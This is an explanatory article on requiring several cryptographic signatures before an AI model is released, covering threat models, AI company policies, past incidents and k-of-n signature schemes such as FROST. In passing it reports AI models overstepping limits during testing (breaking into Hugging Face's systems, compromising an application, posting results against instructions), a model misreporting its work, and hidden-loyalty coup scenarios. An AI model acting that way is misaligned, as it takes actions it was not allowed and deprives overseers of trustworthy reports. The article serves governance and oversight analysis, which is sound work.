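# Requiring several signatures before an AI model is released or promoted

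## What does it mean to require several signatures before an AI model is released?

A multi-signature release rule lets an AI model leave development only after a set number of authorised people or organisations have each signed for it. The rule might require signatures from two of three named people, for example, or four of seven. The computers that deploy the model check the signatures and will not load a model that lacks them, whoever gives the order.

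Armies, banks and holders of cryptocurrency use rules of this kind so that no one can carry out a dangerous or irreversible act alone. AI companies have adopted part of the idea. *Frontier Model Security* (2023), from Claude's developer Anthropic, called for two-party control over the systems companies use to train and deploy advanced AI. But no AI company appears to have publicly described a release process in which several people sign cryptographically and the servers count the signatures. For AI models, the full rule is a proposal that combines parts that work in other fields.

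### From training run to public service

Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Heron. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The company saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. There may be dozens of checkpoints with similar names, and the engineers pick one as the candidate for release.

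At this stage Heron is in the development environment, the machines on which researchers train, alter and test models. The production environment is a separate set of machines that serves real users. Between the two, most companies have a period of internal use, when staff work with the model on their own code and research. Moving a model to a more exposed stage is called a promotion, and the point at which the system allows or refuses the move is called a release gate.

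Testing fills much of the time before a public launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for updates to ChatGPT. Staff run the candidate on standard test sets, experts talk to it, and safety evaluations check how it responds to malicious users and in high-stakes conversations. A small number of users then try it in a comparison with the existing model. Finally, someone decides whether to launch, and the signature rule governs how that decision is carried out on the machines.

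For Heron, the engineers first compute a hash of every file in the release. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula derives from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common formula, yields 64 characters however large the file is. If anyone changes a single digit of the weights, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The engineers collect the hashes in a manifest, which covers the weights and the other files that shape Heron's behaviour, such as its standing instructions and the settings of the filters that screen its answers.

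Each signer then uses a private key, which is a secret number, to produce a digital signature on the manifest. Any computer can use the matching public key to check that the signature came from that private key and that the manifest has not changed since. Suppose the company has named five signers and requires signatures from three of them, a quorum of 3 of 5. When an engineer orders the promotion, the deployment system recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, checks the signatures against the five public keys and counts the distinct signers. If it counts fewer than three, it does not promote Heron, even if the chief executive orders it to. A chief executive who is one of the five signers can supply only one of the three signatures.

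### Which events a gate could cover

**Public release** is the obvious event to require signatures for. The company might run Heron on its own servers and sell access, or publish the weights for anyone to download. It can withdraw a hosted model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it took about 24 hours to roll back a faulty version of GPT-4o, but it cannot recall weights that strangers have already copied. Updates raise the same issue as first launches. OpenAI had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and after the faulty one it concluded that no launch is really small.

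**First internal use** comes earlier, and several incidents in 2026 showed why it matters. In July OpenAI (2026) reported that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a gate on public release would not have applied to it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that in the same period OpenAI disclosed it had pulled back an unreleased model that had, among other things, posted benchmark results publicly against instructions. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that an internal Anthropic research model compromised one company's internet-facing application during a test.

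Transformer gives two further reasons for concern about models that the public never sees. Researchers often work with versions that lack the usual safeguards, which a malicious insider or an intruder could misuse. Internal models also help to build their successors. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, so a model that sabotaged its work could damage later models before any public launch. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but neither sets a minimum standard for managing them.

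The gate for internal use is hard to place. Signers need test results before they can decide, but the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened during testing, so a gate after testing would have come too late for both. To cover such cases, a company would have to treat a test run with weakened safeguards as a separate promotion with its own, probably smaller, quorum.

Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that monitored internal use of the model OpenAI pulled back revealed behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. Signers asked to approve its first internal use would have seen nothing in those tests to warn them. A signature requirement could still have had a role later, when OpenAI restored limited access, because a company can require fresh signatures before a suspended model returns to service.

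**Copying weights out of a secure store** requires a separate safeguard, because a company can check for signatures on its own servers but a copy may run on servers that don't. The weights themselves have to be unusable without permission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a proposal called model locking, in which AI chips would encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could continue training and testing the model inside an authorised environment, but nobody could deploy or transfer it until a third party granted the decryption key. The paper presents this as a way to delay or gate deployment and does not claim that it prevents every kind of loss of control. Model locking would still allow testing, for example, and the Hugging Face incident began inside OpenAI's own test environment.

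**Changing a live model's instructions or safeguards** can alter its behaviour without changing its weights. Many of these changes are made through the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before a user's first message. In April 2026 Anthropic added one instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers shorter. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, broader tests then revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it. A gate that checked only the hash of the weights would not have detected the change, so Heron's manifest includes the instructions and the filter settings.

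A strict gate on live changes can delay urgent fixes, though. When GPT-4o showed faulty behaviour in April 2025, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, late on a Sunday night, and then began the full rollback. If that change had needed signatures from three people who were asleep, the problem would have lasted longer for users. Any such gate therefore needs an emergency override, a recorded way to act without the normal quorum when waiting would do harm.

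### The threats the rule is meant to meet

The most ordinary threat is a **mistaken release**, in which a model or part of one goes out without anyone having decided to release it. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code because of a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). An engineer could make the same kind of mistake with model weights by choosing the wrong folder or checkpoint. A quorum pauses the release so that several people can look at it first. How much this helps depends on what they see. If the signing screen displays only a hash, the signers can't see what their approval will do, which is called blind signing, and they will approve the wrong folder as readily as the right one.

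A quorum is most useful against a **stolen account**. LiteLLM is an open-source library that many programs use to call language models. In March 2026, attackers used an exposed publishing token to upload two releases containing credential-stealing malware, according to OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026). heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* puts the library's downloads at around 3.4 million a day and reports that the two releases were available for more than five hours. The attackers needed only one maintainer's credentials, whereas under a rule of 3 of 5 they would have needed three people's keys.

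That advantage shrinks if one weakness exposes several keys at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build process. If five signers all rely on the same compromised tool, they may offer little more protection than a single signer.

Requiring several signatures for a model's release does not stop people from using stolen accounts to reach the model afterward. In April 2026 a handful of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to a limited number of companies, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported. They reportedly used the credentials of someone who worked for a contractor (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic had already decided to promote the model to limited testing, so even a perfectly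 enforced signature rule would not have prevented the access.

The third threat is a **rogue employee**, including a well-meaning one who skips the rules. Elon Musk's company xAI had two such episodes with its chatbot Grok in 2025. In February, someone added an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, quoted by Fortune (2025), blamed an employee who thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. In May, Grok began bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of its system.

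In its statement on the May episode, which VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised new measures to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review. Both accounts are xAI's own, and both place the fault with individuals. Even so, the review rule in the May case evidently failed because it was not enforced by the live system, which would accept a change that had not been reviewed.

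The last threat is **a leader or small group acting alone**. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for taking it seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They start from a limit on seizing power that has held throughout history. Anyone attempting a coup needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and those people can refuse. AI that could do their work would weaken this check, and the report describes three ways in which that could happen:

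- Heads of state or military leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- People who control an AI project could train a hidden loyalty into its models. The models would pass security tests, enter service with armies and governments, and act on that loyalty later.
- A few insiders could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them for strategy, weapons development and cyber operations that no rival could match.

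The argument depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace most of the people a coup would otherwise need, and no such coup has happened. Applying it to release rules is an inference, but a fairly direct one, because a quorum restores the need for other people's cooperation at one point in the process.

Requiring several signatures protects against the three routes to different degrees. If a chief executive openly orders staff to strip a model's safeguards and run a private copy, signers can refuse. Their refusal works only if the requirement covers internal use and live changes, and if the chief executive cannot dismiss the signers, edit the list of public keys or rewrite the deployment software. The requirement offers much less protection against a hidden loyalty, because the signers see a model that passes its tests and have no reason to withhold their signatures.

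If signatures are required only for public release, insiders can still use a model they have kept to themselves, and signers who refuse to release it would leave those insiders as its only users. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects share their capabilities with several independent parties. A rule that only lets signers block a release works against that recommendation.

### What a signature can establish

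Once Heron has passed its gate, the company holds a manifest with three valid signatures. People can easily infer too much from this record because it bears on three separate questions: whether this is the right file, whether the authorised people agreed, and whether their judgement was good.

Comparing the hashes checks integrity, meaning that the files being released are the ones the signers approved. If someone swaps in another checkpoint after approval, the comparison fails. The hashes do not show that the safety team tested the approved checkpoint. The release also needs an attestation, which is a signed statement of fact. For example, an attestation might state that a named team ran a named evaluation on the files with these hashes and that the model passed.

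A quorum is meant to ensure that enough authorised people agree to a release. The deployment system can verify that three of the five listed keys signed the manifest, but not that the rightful owner used each key, that no signer was under pressure, or that anyone read the test results first.

Signatures give the least assurance against errors of judgement, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows. OpenAI released the version it intended to, after a deliberate internal decision. The standard evaluations looked good, and the users in the small trial liked the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI later said that launching it had been the wrong call. Three executives looking at the same favourable results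 would probably all have signed. Requiring a signature from the expert testers might have changed the outcome. OpenAI made a similar change afterwards, committing to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measured results look good.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily catch more faults. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code with a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful. Anthropic reports that the change had passed multiple human and automated code reviews and several layers of testing, and that engineers then needed over a week to find the cause. The company later gave two of its models the faulty code to review, along with the related code needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug that the original reviews had missed, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

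## Who has to agree before an AI company releases a model today?

At the large AI companies, executives decide whether to release a model, and published policies specify whom they have to involve. Some of the people named in those policies must consent before the release. Others can stop a release, but nobody has to ask them first, and it goes ahead if they stay silent. Many more only advise. A quorum counts only consent, so in Heron's 3-of-5 quorum, a signer who is undecided or has never heard of the launch holds it up as much as one who refuses.

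### Anthropic: two executives, and sometimes two more bodies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) comes closest to a two-person rule. It covers catastrophic risks and relies on Risk Reports, in which the company describes the dangers its models pose, the protections in place, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts draft each report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment that depends on it can go ahead.

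The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. It seems to require both to approve, since the RSO's listed duties include approving deployment decisions, so either could block a release. But the RSO is a member of staff, and the policy does not limit who can appoint or remove them. A chief executive who could replace a reluctant RSO would be closer to having sole control.

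The Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of the directors, normally hear of the decision after the two executives have made it. But both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic would be using such an analysis if it judged that AI systems like its new model put the world at high risk, but argued that the model would add little because rivals already sell equally dangerous ones. The decision then needs four approvals instead of two, and the Board and the Trust must each reach a decision as a group before giving theirs.

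The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role". In practice, the chief executive and the RSO probably decide, because they receive the report first. The policy is stricter about cuts to the public version of a report. Any one of the chief executive, the RSO, the Board and the Trust can decide that the company has cut so much that readers can't assess the report. Similar wording for marginal risk would keep the two executives from deciding alone that they need nobody else's approval.

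These approvals also apply to a report, not to a particular set of files. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than for each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require the Board or the Trust to approve it. Part of the review for internal use can happen after a model is already in use. In the next Risk Report, the company considers whether its decisions to use certain powerful models internally still seem reasonable. To turn these approvals into a release gate, Anthropic would have to tie each one to the manifest of a single model.

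The policy is also fairly easy to change. The chief executive and the RSO propose amendments, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Trust, so the Trust could lose its vote on marginal risk without consenting. Version 3.4 is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026.

The criteria that approvers apply have also changed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with a commitment to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other cases, the approvers weigh risks against benefits. An RSO who could refuse under the first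 version by pointing to a missing safeguard would now more often have to defend a judgement against a chief executive who weighs the same evidence differently.

### OpenAI: one decision-maker, with a board that can step in

At OpenAI, one person can approve a release. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews each release that the framework covers. The group reads a report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones.

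The recommendation goes to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Under the framework, the group explicitly has no veto and no power to "filibuster", and leadership can decide without its participation. Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. If Heron were OpenAI's model and every member opposed its release, the chief executive could still launch it after concluding that the safeguards were sufficient.

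The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the chief executive's decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 reinforced this arrangement. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company, the nonprofit keeps control of the new for-profit corporation. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the nonprofit's safety committee would have the right to control safety procedures and halt the release of models. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) thought the most important concession was that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

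A committee that can halt a release has real power, but it must learn about the launch in time to use it. If its members don't know about Heron, the company can release the model without them. Requiring the committee's signature would prevent that. The requirement could cause delay, but it would also give the staff who want to launch a strong reason to keep the committee informed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what are effectively release gates. A model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so it is unclear how often the group sees a model before it advances.

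OpenAI has also suggested an earlier checkpoint than any of these. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It said it is working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

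Who decides on releases at OpenAI may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI's companion *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, still refers readers to the 2025 decision process. It adds that the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for the EU.

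Outside evaluators have also begun to work inside OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi describes the company's agreements with four groups that will investigate its models and publish what they find.

### Other developers

Five other companies published frameworks in 2025 that keep the final decision inside the company. Microsoft gave the decision on deploying a high-risk model to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance, or to their delegates. Amazon left the go/no-go decision to its senior leadership, who would first review an evaluation of the safeguards. Meta relied on the judgement of senior decision-makers. Google DeepMind required internal councils to approve its response when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability, and listed its AGI Safety Council as one that might do so. xAI planned to make particular employees responsible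 for particular risks.

These documents identify roles and groups but do not specify how many members of a group have to agree. "Senior leadership" could mean a unanimous committee or one executive whom nobody contradicts. A signature rule would force each company to decide, because software cannot check for enough approvals until someone has listed the approvers and set the number required.

### The controls that already need two people

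AI companies do use two-person controls, mainly to protect model weights from theft. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy, and the October 2024 entry contains a plan for restricting access to the weights. The plan was not binding, though Anthropic noted that many of its security measures were already in place. An engineer who needed the weights would go through these steps:

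1. The system prompts the engineer to use a hardware security key, a small device that an attacker with only a stolen password would not have.
2. The engineer gives a reason for needing access.
3. Another employee approves the request.
4. The system grants the smallest set of permissions that will do the job, and the access is temporary.

Ending engineers' access afterwards matters as much as approving it, because a thief who took over an account with permanent access could use it at any time without approval. The plan also made code review mandatory for production code, so that engineers could not get around the access rules by secretly changing the software that handles the weights.

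Anthropic later put two-party approval into practice. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation among the security measures, along with limits on outgoing bandwidth, which slow the copying of very large files out of the company's systems.

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 had to withstand, even though a two-person rule seems like a defence against insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explains that the danger behind ASL-3 was that many people might use an unguarded model to make chemical, biological, radiological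 or nuclear weapons. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. Because few employees could steal the weights, Anthropic thought they did not add much to the risk.

The argument is reasonable for that danger, because a jailbreak posted online can reach thousands of people, while a stolen copy may stay with whoever stole it. It is much weaker for an insider who wants to use a powerful model privately, since that person needs only one copy. Two-party authorisation still offers some protection against employees, because they need a colleague's approval. But given the exclusion, Anthropic did not promise that the whole system would stop a capable insider, let alone two working together.

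Anthropic's policy sets a stricter standard for insider threats once AI can automate AI research. It recommends that developers show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require restricting everyone, including the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it on its own. Anthropic's plans for that level of capability include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems.

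OpenAI describes similar controls in less detail. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs. For highly capable models, OpenAI also requires several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, with full records and a way to undo each change.

None of this amounts to a quorum for release. A rule on access determines whether an engineer may handle Heron's weights at a given time. The engineer and the colleague who approves the request may have no authority to launch a model, and the colleague may consider only whether the stated reason for access makes sense. The people with that authority work under policies that do not describe any technical check on their decision. If Anthropic's chief executive and RSO agree to release a model, someone has to tell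 the engineers, and the policy does not require the servers to confirm that both approved.

Access controls could still stop some unauthorised launches. If the production servers can fetch new weights only after two employees approve, a rogue engineer needs a colleague's approval. But any colleague with approval rights could give it, including a friend on the same team who trusts the engineer and doesn't look closely. A release quorum would require approval from the particular people the company had made responsible for the decision.

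### Would more signatures have changed past decisions?

**Grok's system prompt** is the case where a quorum would most probably have helped. By xAI's account, one employee made the February 2025 change alone. If a second signature had been required, a colleague would have had to read and accept responsibility for an instruction to ignore criticism of the company's owner. The colleague might still have liked the instruction and signed.

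The May change would have been harder to prevent, because someone circumvented xAI's existing review process. Requiring more reviewers would have helped only if the servers rejected any prompt without valid signatures and the person making the change could not turn that check off.

**The Deployment Safety Board** was a joint body that Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review new versions of OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, before release. People later disagreed over which versions the board had approved and which needed its approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing search users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, but later acknowledged that it had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

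The other dispute was inside OpenAI, over what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told colleagues. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Altman told directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for evidence, she found it had approved only one. Altman also reportedly said that OpenAI's lawyers did not think GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, needed the joint board's approval, but the company's top lawyer did not know where he had got that impression. OpenAI's public position rests on a 2024 review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the directors briefly removed Altman in 2023 because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety.

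With signatures, Toner could have quickly checked whether the board had approved each enhancement, without relying on anyone's recollection. If OpenAI's servers had required those signatures for every new version, an informal claim that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt would not have been enough to launch it. Someone would have had to change the rule, which would have left a record. A check on OpenAI's servers could not have prevented the test in India, because Microsoft already had the model and ran Bing on its own servers. Microsoft's servers would have needed to make the same check.

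The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users, would probably have passed a simple quorum, and OpenAI's formal safety process was not designed to catch flattery either. The Preparedness Framework that the company had published earlier that month covers weapons, cyberattacks and runaway AI research. The Safety Advisory Group would therefore have had no clear reason to examine the update, and even if it had, it could only have made a recommendation.

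The expert testers who had doubts could not block the release. Giving them one of five signatures, with any three enough to approve, would not have changed that, because the other signers could have approved it without them. OpenAI would have had to make the testers' signature compulsory. Even then, some of them might have signed, because their complaint was mild and the other results were good. But the managers would at least have had to find out what was behind the doubts before launching.

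A company can turn down its own model without any cryptography. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release **GPT-6.1 Astra**, about four weeks after its *Path to Astra* had classed the earlier Astra as the first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users. Jain also said that the new model was less inclined than its predecessors to give up when a task became difficult, but that a more persistent model may also be more likely to overstep.

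A quorum would have produced the same result here, because the company's leaders did not want to release the model. It would have mattered if they had disagreed with the safety team. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive could have launched GPT-6.1 Astra over Jain's objections unless the board intervened. A rule requiring the head of safety systems to sign would have prevented that for as long as Jain held the key. The rule would also have applied if leadership had changed its mind a month later, since the company would still have had the weights.

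## How does a scheme that needs k of n signatures work?

Heron's 3-of-5 quorum uses the simplest scheme, a list of separate signatures and a program that counts them. The signers don't have to coordinate, because each one signs the manifest on their own device when it suits them.

*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for robots. Before a robot installs a new skill, its control computer checks the package's signatures against a folder of trusted public keys. The operator can remove a signer by deleting one file. The gate uses Ed25519, a common signature scheme, and takes about 30 millionths of a second to check each signature. The paper's quorum formula counts the submitted signatures that are valid and come from a trusted key. Code that followed the formula literally might count the same signature three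 times if one signer submitted it three times, so Heron's deployment system counts distinct signers instead.

A list of keys works only if the verifier can store several keys and count signatures. Many systems, including ordinary cryptocurrency accounts and chips that check their software at startup, accept only one signature from one key. For several people to control such a system, they have to share a single key.

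### Splitting one key into shares

The standard way to divide a key comes from Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*. Shamir considered a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it, but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, this takes 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys, so Shamir used a polynomial instead.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Each person receives one point on the line:

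- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

Two points determine a line, so any two people can find the line's value at x = 0, which is the secret. They multiply each share by a weight that depends only on who is taking part, then add the results. For persons 1 and 3, the weights are 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2 and 1/(1 − 3) = −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The weights therefore become 7 and 5, and the sum is 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, so the secret is 95 modulo 11, or 7.

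One share reveals nothing about the secret. Person 1 knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if it were 1, the slope would be 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely no matter how much computing power Person 1 has.

For a quorum of k, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1, so Heron's 3-of-5 rule would need one of degree 2. With Ed25519, the modulus is a 76-digit prime.

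### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir suggested that a company could sign its cheques with a key split into shares. Each executive would carry a magnetic card holding one share. A signing machine would accept any three cards, rebuild the key, sign the cheque and destroy the key.

The shares protect the key in storage, but the whole key exists inside the machine while it is being used. Malware there could copy it the first time this happens, and whoever received the copy could then sign anything without the executives.

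A threshold signature avoids this. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, define a threshold scheme as one in which several parties carry out a cryptographic calculation together without combining the key in any single place. The calculation is especially easy to divide in a Schnorr signature, whose main part is

z = r + c × s

Here s is the private key, r is a nonce (a random number used only once), and c is a challenge, a hash that depends on the message. Because s is a weighted sum of the shares, each signer can compute one part of z, and anyone can add the parts to get z.

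Take the shares from the example and suppose the challenge is 2. Signer 1 picks the nonce 1, and signer 3 picks the nonce 2.

- Signer 1 computes 1 + 2 × 7 × 10 = 141, which leaves 9.
- Signer 3 computes 2 + 2 × 5 × 5 = 52, which leaves 8.
- The two results add up to 17, which leaves 6.

Someone with the whole key would have computed the same answer, (1 + 2) + 2 × 7 = 17. Neither signer has revealed their share, because the secret nonces mask the shares.

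### FROST, round by round

RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), specifies a full protocol based on this idea. The document records the consensus of an internet research group and is not a formal standard.

FROST needs a one-way operation. It uses a fixed public point B on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Adding s copies of B together gives s·B. Computers can do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover s from s·B. The group's public key is P = s·B.

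Suppose three of Heron's signers are available. A coordinator, which can be any machine and holds no secrets, passes messages between them.

In round one, signer i generates two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, by hashing fresh random bytes with its key share. The signer keeps the nonces and sends the coordinator the points Dᵢ = dᵢ·B and Eᵢ = eᵢ·B, which commit the signer to the nonces without revealing them.

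**Round two: signature shares.** The coordinator sends each signer the manifest and the full list of commitments. Each signer then computes:

- a binding factor ρᵢ for each participant, which is a hash of the public key, the manifest, all the commitments and that participant's number
- the joint commitment R, which is the sum of Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ over all three signers
- the challenge c, which is a hash of R, P and the manifest
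- the signature share zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + λᵢsᵢc, where sᵢ is the signer's key share and λᵢ is its weight

The signer returns zᵢ and deletes the nonces.

**Aggregation.** The coordinator adds the three signature shares to get z. The finished signature is the pair (R, z).

**Verification.** The deployment system recomputes c and checks that

z·B = R + c·P

The equation holds because the nonces in z add up to the nonce that corresponds to R, and the weighted key shares add up to s. A verifier makes the same check for a single signer, and it doesn't show how many people took part.

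The binding factors tie each signer's answer to one manifest and one set of commitments. Without them, an attacker who ran many signing sessions at once could combine the answers into a signature on something nobody had approved.

Using each nonce only once is just as important. If a signer reused a nonce, an attacker could collect several of that signer's signature shares and solve for the signer's key share. Ordinary Ed25519 software calculates its nonce from the message, but Connolly and colleagues warn that doing so in a threshold scheme can expose the whole key.

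If one of the three signers sends a bad share or drops out, the attempt fails. The coordinator can find a bad share by checking whether zᵢ·B = Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ + cλᵢ·Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is that signer's own public key, and then retry with a different signer. A malicious coordinator can block a release by making attempts fail, but it cannot forge a signature. FROST can also produce a valid signature on a manifest that nobody has read, so Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message before signing it.

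### Creating, replacing and refreshing shares

FROST leaves open how the signers get their key shares. One option is a trusted dealer, a person or machine that generates the key, splits it and sends out the shares. The dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial used to split the key, so signers can check that their shares all come from the same polynomial. However, they cannot verify that the dealer deleted the key, and a dealer who kept a copy could approve releases alone, with signatures that look exactly like the quorum's.

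Distributed key generation removes the need for a dealer. Every signer picks a random number and splits it among the group by Shamir's method. Each signer adds up the pieces they receive, and the total is their key share. The key is the sum of all the random numbers, and it never exists in one place. IPTF, an Ethereum group that publishes guidance for institutions, includes this step in its model for safekeeping digital assets. A list needs neither a dealer nor this step, because all five signers generate their own keys.

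Replacing a signer is also simpler with a list. The company deletes one public key and adds another, and the old key stops counting as soon as the servers have the new list. With shares, the public key stays the same and a departing signer may keep a copy of their share, so the remaining signers have to refresh theirs by moving to a new polynomial with the same secret.

In the example, the group could add 2x to the line, making it 7 + 5x. The shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 1, 6 and 0, but the secret is still 7. An attacker who combined signer 1's old share with signer 2's new one would get 3 instead of 7. The signers can generate the polynomial they add jointly, as they generated the key, so nobody has to see the secret.

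Regular refreshing makes it harder to steal shares gradually, since an attacker has to steal k of them between one refresh and the next. But it relies on signers deleting their old shares. If signers 1 and 3 both left and kept their old shares, they could still combine 10 and 5 to recover the current key, 7, and sign with it, which former signers can't do when signatures are checked against a list of current signers.

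A refresh is also difficult when some signers are away. Kondi, Magri and colleagues (2019) designed a refresh method for cryptocurrency wallets whose devices are not all online at once, described in *Refresh When You Wake Up*.

### Which form suits a release decision?

For a quorum of 3 of 5 using Ed25519, the two forms compare as follows:

| | List of separate signatures | Plain threshold signature |
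|---|---|---|
| Who signed | The record identifies the keys | The record hides them |
| Size of the signatures | 192 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Size of the public keys | 160 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Interaction | Each signer acts alone | The chosen signers exchange messages in two rounds |
| Audit | Check three ordinary signatures | Check one signature, then investigate how the group created and stored the shares |

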